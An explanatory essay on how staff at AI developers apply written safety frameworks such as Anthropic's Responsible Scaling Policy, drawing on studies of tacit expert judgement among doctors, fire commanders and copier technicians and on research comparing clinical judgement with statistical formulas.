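# Unwritten Judgement and Written Rules: What Studies of Expert Practice Suggest About How AI Developers Apply Their Safety Frameworks

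## Written safety frameworks and the judgement they leave to staff

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which capabilities would make its models dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

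A developer's safety staff apply its safety framework when they test models, write risk assessments, build safeguards or approve decisions. Studies of doctors, fire commanders and engineers have found that experts often follow unwritten rules alongside the written ones. Do safety staff do the same, and if so, should people outside the company be reassured or worried?

A restaurant kitchen shows the pattern on a small scale. Official guidance in the United States is that poultry should reach 74°C inside. An experienced cook knows this figure, but on a busy night presses the meat with a thumb and looks at the juice instead of measuring the temperature. The 74°C figure is a written standard, which somebody with authority has set so that other people can check whether the cook has met it. The thumb test is a rule of thumb, a simple and usually unwritten rule that an expert uses to decide with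 limited time or information.

The cook's rule relies on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The cook can tell an apprentice that the meat should spring back, but not exactly how much. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea well known in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face. Having tacit knowledge does not make the cook reliable. Food-safety officials warn that the look of the meat and its juice is a poor guide, and the thermometer is needed for the one plate in several hundred that the cook misjudges by touch.

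### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have four parts: a threshold, a test, a safeguard and an approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how much judgement each part can leave to staff. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

A threshold is a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, but it gives no figure for "significantly".

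Staff then need tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic studied how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The most convenient test is a rule-out test, because if the model fails it, staff can conclude that the model is below the threshold. They can conclude much less from a pass, since a model may do well on the test and still be of little use to someone attempting the real task.

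Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement that staff make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It made the change because predefined tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. In the current version of its framework, the company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

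The rules on safeguards have changed in the same way. For the weapons threshold just described, Anthropic still names measures it will maintain or improve, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Earlier editions also listed required controls for each of several "AI Safety Levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

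Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed that. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. For future capability levels, it has replaced fixed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid", with descriptions of the argument a developer should be able to make. For the weapons threshold, that is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that people may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment.

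### One decision, from draft to board

Anthropic brings the separate judgements together at approval, mainly through the Risk Report. This is a published assessment of the overall risk from its models, which the company must issue every three to six months. A system card, by contrast, is published with a particular model and describes that model's tests and safeguards. A Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks, and its approval directly affects what Anthropic develops and releases next.

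Internal specialists first assess the risks and draft the report. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, the drafters use eight numbered claims to make their case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They judge expected harm from known misalignment to be "low" and a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed to be "very unlikely". In some supporting claims they go only as far as "somewhat unlikely", and the report acknowledges that one claim rests on the company's experience with its earlier models. The policy provides no scale for such words, so the drafters have to decide how much evidence each one needs.

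Anthropic then commits to seeking comprehensive internal feedback on the draft, covering weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The policy lets the drafters decide whether to revise the report in response, but requires that the criticism go with the report to the people who approve it.

Those people are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official who oversees the framework. Together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. Anthropic also makes judgement a formal part of the officer's job, which includes "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", proposing changes to the policy, and receiving reports that someone has broken it.

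After approving the report, the two executives promptly send it, along with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power to choose some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose.

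Outside reviewers have a narrower role. Anthropic must bring in at least one when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

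Much of the policy's firmest wording concerns procedure. For instance, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and outside reviewers must get their copy within a week of the board receiving it. A third party can check whether Anthropic follows rules like these, and Anthropic commissions such a review about once a year. The review covers only procedure, not whether the specialists, the chief executive and the officer reached the right conclusion.

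OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie more of their requirements to named capability levels, at least in the versions of their frameworks in force in December 2025. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI derives these levels from accounts of possible harm, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment. It also includes early-warning tests with alert thresholds, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*.

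Frameworks with named levels still require judgement. OpenAI's safeguards, for example, must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and somebody has to decide when they do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for a version it has since replaced, followed by OpenAI with 33%; Google DeepMind scored 20%. Most of the twelve attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. The scores are low partly because of the criteria, which the researchers describe as aspirational. The finding about wording does not depend on those criteria, and it means that staff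 at most developers must decide much of what happens at a threshold when they reach it.

### Completion, interpretation, departure and revision

"Not following the written rule" can mean several things. Suppose a developer's framework requires that, before releasing a model significantly more capable than its last, staff run a trial in which at least twenty novices attempt a mock weapons task with the model's help.

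The rule sets no length for the trial. The team allows two days, because in earlier trials people who had only an afternoon barely learned to use the model. This is an example of completion, in which staff use judgement to settle something the written rule leaves open.

Now suppose the company builds a model that writes much better code than the last one but knows no more biology. The official in charge has to decide whether it is "significantly more capable", and concludes that the phrase refers to abilities relevant to weapons, so this model can be released without a trial. The official is interpreting the rule by choosing between possible readings of it. The same difficulty could arise in practice, since Anthropic's real policy uses this phrase to determine when a newly released model needs its own published risk analysis.

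The next model clearly needs a trial. Only fourteen of the required twenty novices turn up, the release date stays the same, and the team goes ahead with fourteen. This is a departure, because staff have not done what the rule requires. A month later the company changes "twenty" to "twelve" in the published text and explains that smaller trials had given much the same results. Changing the written rule is a revision.

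Of these cases, only the trial with fourteen people involved disobedience. The team that chose two days disobeyed nothing, because no instruction covered that choice. The official who read "capable" narrowly stayed within the rule, provided that a fair-minded reader could accept that interpretation. A company that changes its own policy by the proper procedure also breaks no rule, because its staff must still follow whichever version is in force.

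However, a decision can be allowed under a framework and still be a poor one. A two-day trial, for example, may be badly designed. Staff can also strain the reading of a rule to get the same result as departing from it, without having to admit a departure, and a revision can turn what was a breach into standard practice. An outsider who looked only for broken rules would miss most of the ways a framework can weaken and most of the ways sensible staff can improve on it.

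Real cases also combine the categories. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its first framework. The company judged the risk minimal and wrote that the delay had allowed better testing. After this small departure, it revised the framework, extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, which made similar delays permissible.

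People could read those three days in four ways, which correspond to the main views of the gap between rule and practice. Those who trust expert judgement hold that unwritten rules carry knowledge no document can contain (researchers in medicine call clinicians' shared versions "mindlines"), so the gap mostly reflects skill. Defenders of written rules hold that experts overrate their own judgement, and that a rule is most valuable when a confident person wants to set it aside. Students of organisational failure hold that practice drifts from the rule in whatever direction the organisation rewards, through small steps that each come to seem normal. Sceptics of the comparison hold that findings about doctors and fire commanders do not apply to AI safety staff, because these staff seldom learn whether they were right, work for the company that writes the rules and face different legal consequences.

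### What outsiders have been able to see

Researchers watched clinicians and fire commanders work and questioned them closely about particular cases to learn how they make decisions. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of safety staff at a leading AI developer.

The nearest thing to a study of how staff apply a safety framework is METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed roughly fifteen employees and examined staff surveys and internal data on models, computing power and staffing. But the team was investigating how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not how staff apply the framework. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators also report that Anthropic redacted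 most of the evidence they had found most informative.

Other outside reviewers had less contact with staff. When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of the company's team that tracks AI research ability. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

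Reviews of this kind can expose disagreement with a developer's conclusions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the research threshold. It is much harder to tell from a finished report how Anthropic's staff debated the question among themselves.

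Access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. METR will publish its risk assessments. Evaluators with this access may in time describe how staff reach decisions, although their task is to assess the models.

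The evidence so far consists mostly of documents, which makes tacit knowledge hard to study. A system card contains the reasons its writers could put into words and the company was willing to publish. If a tester distrusted a result because it "looked wrong", the card may describe an extra test but not the hunch that prompted it. Readers can see completions and interpretations when someone writes them down, and revisions when a company keeps a change log. Departures mostly come to light when the company admits them or an outsider notices a broken public promise.

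Other researchers have also had difficulty establishing how developers apply their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with them, and attribute this to the frameworks being new, scarce public information and the lack of standard audits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, from the wording alone, they cannot distinguish a company that works carefully but has a framework with little detail from one that has a detailed framework but follows it poorly.

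The companies that disclose most also supply most of the cases. Anthropic comes up far more often than any other developer because it publishes marked-up versions of its policy changes, has listed its own lapses and has let outsiders criticise its Risk Reports in public. A count of admitted lapses by company would put Anthropic near the top, but it would largely measure candour. The lack of such admissions from other companies is not evidence that they complied. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to share test results. Outsiders therefore had no written account of how its staff had judged the model.

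## The case for experts' unwritten rules

The view that the gap between rule and practice mostly reflects skill comes from studies of people whom researchers could watch or question at length. One of these, *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”* (Gabbay and le May, 2004), gave medicine the word "mindline". By 2004, campaigners for evidence-based care had spent about a decade urging clinicians to look up the research on a problem, or a guideline summarising it, and apply it to the patient. The study examined how doctors and nurses in English family practices actually used this written advice.

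The researchers chose two general practices with excellent local reputations and did most of their work at one they called Lawndale, a rural teaching practice in the south of England. Over two years they followed nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist (who takes blood samples) on and off. They sat in on ten of the doctors' consulting sessions, four of the nurses' clinics and six rounds of home visits, and often asked clinicians afterwards why they had acted as they did. They also attended practice meetings, listened to conversations in the coffee room, held formal interviews and read the practice's own protocols. They copied remarks and observations on to about 500 sticky notes and grouped them into themes. They then checked their account at an inner-city practice in the north they called Urbchester, whose patients included many students, immigrants and unemployed people.

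The researchers never saw a clinician go through the textbook steps of evidence-based care. Lawndale had plenty of guidelines, on paper and on its computers, but the researchers never saw anyone read one during a consultation, except when pointing at a laminated sheet on the wall while explaining something. The doctors guessed that they used the computer's expert systems less than once a week.

Guidelines had their effect at other times. When a new one arrived in the post, one partner would leaf through it to reassure himself that he didn't need to change anything major, and would talk to his colleagues if it seemed that he did. The nurses used a guideline when a problem was unfamiliar and seldom opened it again once they knew the procedure.

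The clinicians relied instead on mindlines, which Gabbay and le May defined as "collectively reinforced, internalised tacit guidelines". Clinicians begin to form them in training and adjust them through experience, a little reading and, above all, conversation with trusted colleagues. Patients also shape them, as do drug company representatives, whom the clinicians distrusted but admitted might influence them. Lawndale's policy on statins, which lower cholesterol, developed this way. The doctors first made their own decisions about individual patients and compared those decisions in informal chats. Then one partner led an audit, the others argued about it, and somebody agreed to read up on the details and report back.

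Even when the practice wrote a rule down, it relied on trust. The doctor who drafted its heart failure protocol worked mainly from local hospital guidelines, and also drew on two published guidelines and her own experience. A team under a respected cardiologist had written the hospital guidelines, and she assumed the cardiologist had taken account of all the evidence. Her colleagues vigorously debated whether the draft was practicable, suited their patients and might improve their pay, but they rarely questioned the science. This was sensible, because no family doctor has time to review the research on every condition. But if the cardiologist had made a mistake, the whole practice would probably have adopted it.

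### What later studies of mindlines found

The idea of mindlines spread faster than the evidence for it. Wieringa and Greenhalgh (2015), in *10 years of mindlines*, found 340 publications that used the word or cited the original study, but confirmed that 195 of them never mentioned mindlines. They classed 76 as mainly about what clinicians do in practice, and many of those used "mindlines" to mean little more than asking a colleague. A few came closer to the original idea. For instance, researchers studying prescribing found that family doctors kept a personal mental list of familiar drugs and updated it through experience and their social networks.

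Wieringa and Greenhalgh also broadened the idea. They reported that patients develop mindlines of their own, and they objected to treating a mindline as just a mental shortcut, because clinicians reason with it and test it against the case in front of them. This makes the concept richer but harder to define. Wieringa, Engebretsen and colleagues (2018), in *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians*, conceded that its definition was still "somewhat fuzzy". If a mindline can include training, reading, gossip and logic, then probably every clinician has one.

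Smartphones allowed a better test, because they removed one obvious reason for not looking things up. *Exploring How Evidence is Used in Care Through an Organizational Ethnography* (Lander and Balka, 2019) reports on 168 hours of fieldwork, nearly all spent shadowing six internal medicine teams at two teaching hospitals. Clinicians at every level did read while they worked, mostly online summaries of the evidence. Senior doctors drew mainly on experience and on research papers they already knew, while medical students and junior residents relied on the summaries. The researchers concluded that clinicians absorb written evidence into their mindlines as they gain experience. They cautioned that this may not fully apply elsewhere, and that doctors may look things up more when somebody is watching.

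One case from the wards shows why reading did not replace judgement. A medical student and a senior resident had a patient with bacteria growing in a tube that drained the kidney. The resident found advice on urinary catheter infections that said not to treat a positive result in a patient without symptoms, but he was unsure whether it applied to a kidney tube. An article from a specialist society did not settle the question. The student found another summary, which recommended changing the tube. They knew the patient's immune system was weak, but there was no fever. They still had to complete the guidance with their own judgement, and they decided to withhold antibiotics and try to have the tube changed.

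### How fire commanders decide

Family doctors can talk a problem over at lunch, but a fire commander often has less than a minute to decide, so a habit of comparing options or consulting a manual would show up as delay. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents that had tested them. The officers described each incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline, picked out every point at which the officer could have acted differently, and asked what other options there had been.

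At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the commander recognised the situation as a familiar kind and took the usual action for it. Commanders compared options at only 18 points, and at the other 11 they devised a new course of action. The researchers had expected commanders under pressure to compare only two options at a time, and had considered even that a radical hypothesis, but commanders usually compared none. Commanders made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

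Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. The commander takes in the scene, including the colour of the smoke, the type of building and whether anyone is trapped, and matches it to a pattern built up from many earlier fires. The pattern tells the commander what to expect next and which responses are usual. The commander considers these responses one at a time, starting with the most typical, and never scores two plans side by side. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the response at this fire. If it seems to work, the commander gives the order. If there is a snag, the commander adapts the plan or drops it and considers the next one.

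One rescue followed this sequence closely. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, half conscious, on the metal supports of a sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander took less than a minute to choose a way to secure her. He thought first of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He pictured turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He considered a rescue strap, which had the same fault. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which can be buckled from behind, and sent for it.

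However, the belt was made for a firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it as the crew guided her down. Luckily, another crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope around her wrists would have been better. He had found a workable plan very quickly through recognition, but not the best one.

The expectations matter as much as the plan. In another case, an officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water where the fire seemed to be. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He could not explain what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had noticed a mismatch with what he expected, since a house fire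 that hot is usually louder and responds more to water. Such expectations are tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and a written report of the fire might easily have left them out.

The interviews also showed that a good written rule can depend heavily on knowledge it does not contain. Everyone agrees that firefighters should leave a building when the roof is about to collapse, but it is hard to tell when that is. A roof with fire beneath it feels spongy underfoot, but to an inexperienced firefighter all roofs can feel spongy. Klein and colleagues looked for decisions that a complete novice could have made safely by following a simple rule, and found none. Applying the phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's weapons threshold likewise takes knowledge that the threshold does not contain.

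These numbers may be unreliable because the officers were reconstructing their thoughts from memory, sometimes years later, and the interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves. The researchers did not formally check whether different people would have coded the decisions the same way, and they described their results as a source of hypotheses, not firm proof of the model.

Recognition also failed when a fire was unfamiliar. When an oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station, crews from six small towns faced a blaze unlike any they had seen. They struggled for two days and stopped on the third to plan. Containing the fire took a week, and they succeeded largely because of consultants who had dealt with such fires before. Eight of the 18 decisions in which commanders compared options came from this fire. Experienced officers were beginners at this kind of fire,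 so it matters whether people in a new field have had the practice and feedback that trustworthy intuition needs.

### Photocopiers and the limits of a manual

Unlike fire commanders, who had procedures but no script, Xerox's photocopier technicians had manuals that scripted each repair as a chain of tests. The result of each test determined the next step, until the chain ended at a part to adjust or replace. Julian Orr, an anthropologist employed by Xerox, followed the technicians on their rounds and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The manuals worked well for faults that their writers had foreseen, but technicians also met machines that had aged in odd ways, customers who misused their machines and error codes that pointed to the wrong component.

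In the best-known episode, a technician called in a specialist because a machine's error codes did not fit its other symptoms. They could not find the fault using the manual, so they ran the machine repeatedly and told each other stories about past breakdowns, which gave them more things to check, until they could explain all the symptoms. Technicians repeated stories like this one over meals, and anyone who heard it would know to distrust those error codes in future.

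These repairs departed from the manual but served its purpose better than following it would have. Orr's case is stronger than the studies of doctors in one respect, because a technician soon finds out whether the copier works. Xerox came to value the stories and later built a database called Eureka, where technicians could record tips for one another. Some of the unwritten knowledge could therefore be written down once the company asked the people who had it.

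### A rule of thumb that doctors could test

Two American doctors, Lee Green and David Mehr, took this further in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (1997). Doctors at a Michigan hospital were sending about nine in ten patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit, though many did not need to be there. The unit was crowded and expensive. Green and Mehr gave the doctors a card of probabilities and a pocket calculator so they could work out each patient's risk from a statistical formula.

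The doctors' decisions improved. But when the researchers took the card away, the decisions stayed better. The doctors could not have been doing the sums in their heads, so they had presumably learned which signs to look at. Green and Mehr turned this into a decision tree with three questions:

1. Does the patient's electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, show a change in the part called the ST segment? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
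2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it is not, an ordinary bed will do.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of a short list of other warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, choose the coronary care unit, and otherwise an ordinary bed.

A man who has had a heart attack before comes in mainly because he is short of breath, and his tracing shows no ST change. The tree sends him to an ordinary bed after two questions, regardless of the earlier heart attack. If his main complaint had been chest pain, that heart attack would have sent him to the coronary care unit. The formula would have weighed all these facts together. The tree leaves out most of them, yet on the hospital's own cases it picked out more of the real heart attacks than the formula and raised fewer false alarms.

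The tree was tested on few patients at a single hospital, so its exact accuracy may not carry over to others. It also doesn't justify the doctors' original habit of sending almost everybody to the unit. It matters here because it shows that a rule of thumb can be written down. Once Green and Mehr had done that, other people could count the rule's mistakes and compare them with those of a more elaborate rule, which nobody can do with a cook's sense of how chicken should feel.

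### Shared habits can be shared errors

Most of the other studies lack that comparison. Gabbay and le May chose admired practices and did not measure whether their patients did better than patients elsewhere. Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly, and came across errors of judgement. A critic can therefore accept everything these researchers observed and still doubt that unwritten rules are any good.

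The critic has a clear example in Tanzania, where guidelines told clinicians to test feverish patients for malaria wherever a test was available, and to treat those who tested negative only after ruling out other causes. *Guidelines and mindlines* (Chandler, Jones and colleagues, 2008) found that clinicians often treated patients for malaria without a test, or after a negative one. It traced this to shared beliefs that malaria was easier to diagnose than the alternatives, that it was a more acceptable diagnosis, and that missing it was indefensible. These beliefs were mindlines in the full sense, collectively reinforced and internalised, and they led clinicians to treat patients for malaria they did not have, while the real cause of the fever could go unexamined.

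Experts also can't always say accurately what they do. In *Machine says go, doctor says no*, Stewart, Enne and colleagues (2026) studied 159 decisions in English intensive care units where doctors had a rapid test for the bacteria that cause pneumonia. When the test found none, the doctors still prescribed antibiotics in 42 of 48 cases. Some may have had good reason, such as a suspected infection elsewhere in the body. In earlier interviews by Stewart, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), reported in *Guidelines vs mindlines*, one consultant said, "I would always treat the patient and not the result." The doctors in the 2026 study also had an optional algorithm that suggested which drug to use when the test was positive. They reported following it in 60% of cases, but their prescriptions matched it in 32%. This discrepancy is a problem for any study that relies on experts' descriptions of their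 own decisions, as the fireground interviews did.

Defenders of mindlines have never claimed that they are always sound. Gabbay and le May acknowledged that mindlines might look like a dangerous shortcut, and wanted the people whom clinicians trust most to be trained in judging research, so that they would bring better evidence into discussions with colleagues. Wieringa and Greenhalgh argued that mindlines are checked when colleagues disagree or patients fail to recover. Those checks are weak when everyone in the group shares a belief, or when a wrong diagnosis seems correct because the patient would have recovered anyway.

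A better reply is that written rules can spread errors too, and that experts are often the first to notice. *Clinicians' decision-making about broad-spectrum antibiotic prescribing for suspected maternal sepsis during childbirth* (Kingdon, Greenfield and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 clinicians in British maternity care about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The guidelines rely largely on measurements from people who are not pregnant. For example, one warning sign is raised blood lactate, but the exertion of labour raises lactate even without an infection. Twenty-one of the clinicians believed that women were being overtreated with antibiotics, and nine called this a problem. The clinicians generally gave the drugs anyway. One obstetrician said, "You don't have to think it; it's not really a decision."

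Other work by the same team suggests that the clinicians' doubts have some basis. Of 839 women treated for suspected sepsis in labour, only 36 had harmful bacteria in their blood cultures. But a negative culture does not prove that a woman had no infection, and no one knows how many deaths early treatment prevents. Some of the clinicians thought a little overtreatment was acceptable for the sake of safety.

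Clinicians in both the British maternity wards and the Tanzanian hospitals believed that missing the disease was worse than treating it needlessly. This belief led clinicians in Tanzania to depart from the guideline, while it kept those in Britain following it. An unwritten belief about which mistake is worse thus helped determine how they used the written rule, and a reader who had only the guideline could not have predicted what they would do.

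The studies show convincingly that skilled people need knowledge their rules do not contain, but not that experts generally do better than a rule when the two conflict. The best way to find that out in any particular trade is still Green and Mehr's method of writing down experts' habits and counting the errors they produce.

### What this view predicts for safety staff

There is no direct study of safety staff, so this view has to be tested against what AI developers publish. If it is right, staff who go beyond the text will mostly be filling its gaps or interpreting it, for example by adding tests that no rule required. Outright departures from the rules should be rare, and staff should be able to show that any departure served the rule's purpose. Habits should also differ between companies, because colleagues form them together, so two developers might apply similar wording differently.

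This view also implies that following a framework to the letter would sometimes lead to a worse decision. Suppose a framework names a test that nearly every new model passes. Staff who run it and report the score have obeyed the rule but learned almost nothing about how dangerous a model is. A colleague who designs a harder test is using the kind of knowledge that Orr's technicians had. Anthropic has rejected a literal reading of its own policy in at least one dispute.

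Expert judgement should also depart from written rules in both directions. An experienced doctor sometimes withholds a drug that the guideline allows and sometimes gives one that it does not mention. Safety staff exercising the same sort of judgement should sometimes be stricter than their framework requires, even when that delays a release. If nearly all their unwritten decisions make release easier, expertise is a poor explanation for them.

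## The case for following written rules

Green and Mehr's comparison of a written rule with doctors' own decisions follows about a century of similar research. In these studies the rule has usually done as well as the expert or better, and defenders of written rules take this as a warning to anyone confident enough to overrule one.

One of the earliest comparisons concerned parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts from the records of men who came before the Illinois Parole Board, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He gave each man one point for every fact in his favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

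Burgess also compared his points with forecasts by two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's method. When they expected a man to break it, one was right 30% of the time and the other 51%, the same as Burgess's method. The method also produced a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

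The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The question in each had to have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, and the expert and the formula had to work from the same information. By "clinical" he meant any informal judgement by a specialist. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, which Meehl later wrote with Grove, also included judgements that specialists reach by talking a case over with colleagues. Under that definition, the judgement of a committee of safety staff would count as clinical too.

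Meehl found that the formulas were seldom worse than the experts and often much better, though he still thought expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Whether an AI model has crossed a threshold is the sort of question he thought formulas suited, because the answer is yes or no. Experts are still needed to judge what harm a new kind of model might do, because that question is open-ended.

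A later, larger review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In Recht's summary of the results, the formula was substantially better in 46% of the comparisons, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the expert was substantially better in fewer than 6%. The 46% figure depends on the method of analysis, and Grove and colleagues give a range of 33% to 47%.

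So experts matched the formulas about half the time. In those cases, the argument for a formula is that it costs less and other people can check it. The studies came from medicine and psychology, and their results may not apply to a field as different as AI testing.

### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

Burgess knew which men had gone back to crime, and could choose his facts accordingly. It is more surprising that a formula can beat an expert when it contains nothing except that expert's own habits. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, explained this by pointing out that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted expert may judge the same case differently on two different days. Each judgement is therefore a mixture of the expert's usual policy and an error that has nothing to do with the case:

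judgement = (weight 1 × fact 1) + (weight 2 × fact 2) + … + error

In an invented example, a parole officer rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and in practice adds 10 points for each earlier conviction and 20 points if the prisoner has no job to go to. Robert has three convictions and no job, so the officer's policy gives him 50. Simon has four convictions and a job, so it gives him 40. But the officer meets Robert on a cheerful morning and gives him 42, an error of −8, then meets Simon late on a Friday and gives him 47, an error of +7. The officer has now rated Simon as the greater risk, although Robert is the greater risk by the officer's own standards.

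The officer may not be able to state these weights, but a statistician can estimate them by finding the weights that best reproduce several hundred of the officer's past ratings. The officer's moods are unrelated to convictions or jobs, so their effects largely cancel out over many cases. The resulting formula gives Robert 50 and Simon 40. If the officer's policy has any merit, the formula will usually apply it better than the officer does.

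Goldberg tested the idea on ratings that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Hospitals had diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked the formula and the ratings against the diagnoses. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When he built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

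He used an equation to show where the advantage comes from:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All the terms are correlations, for which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

- rₐ is the expert's accuracy.
- Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcome.
- G is how closely the expert's policy agrees with that best sum.
- Rₛ is how closely the expert's judgements stick to the expert's own policy.
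- C measures any real insight that a weighted sum misses, such as two scores that matter only in combination.

A formula always applies its policy consistently, so Rₛ is 1, everything after the plus sign is zero, and the formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ. For the average psychologist in the study, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which gives the formula an accuracy of 0.31. The psychologists' Rₛ was only 0.77, which alone would have reduced their accuracy to 0.24, but their extra insight raised it to 0.28.

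The gap between 0.31 and 0.28 is small, and it may be even smaller for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, such as predicting bankruptcies and forecasting the weather. Formulas modelled on people's judgements were more accurate than the people themselves in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in accuracy of 0.07 across all tasks. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, too little to rule out chance. Correcting for measurement error in a smaller set of tasks raised the overall gain to 0.23, so the true size of the gain is uncertain.

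A formula fitted to an expert's decisions also reproduces the expert's mistakes. The Tanzanian clinicians who overtreated malaria shared a policy, and following a formula based on their decisions would have led to the same unnecessary prescriptions more consistently. Using such a formula removes inconsistency, but only comparing the decisions with patients' outcomes can show that the policy is wrong.

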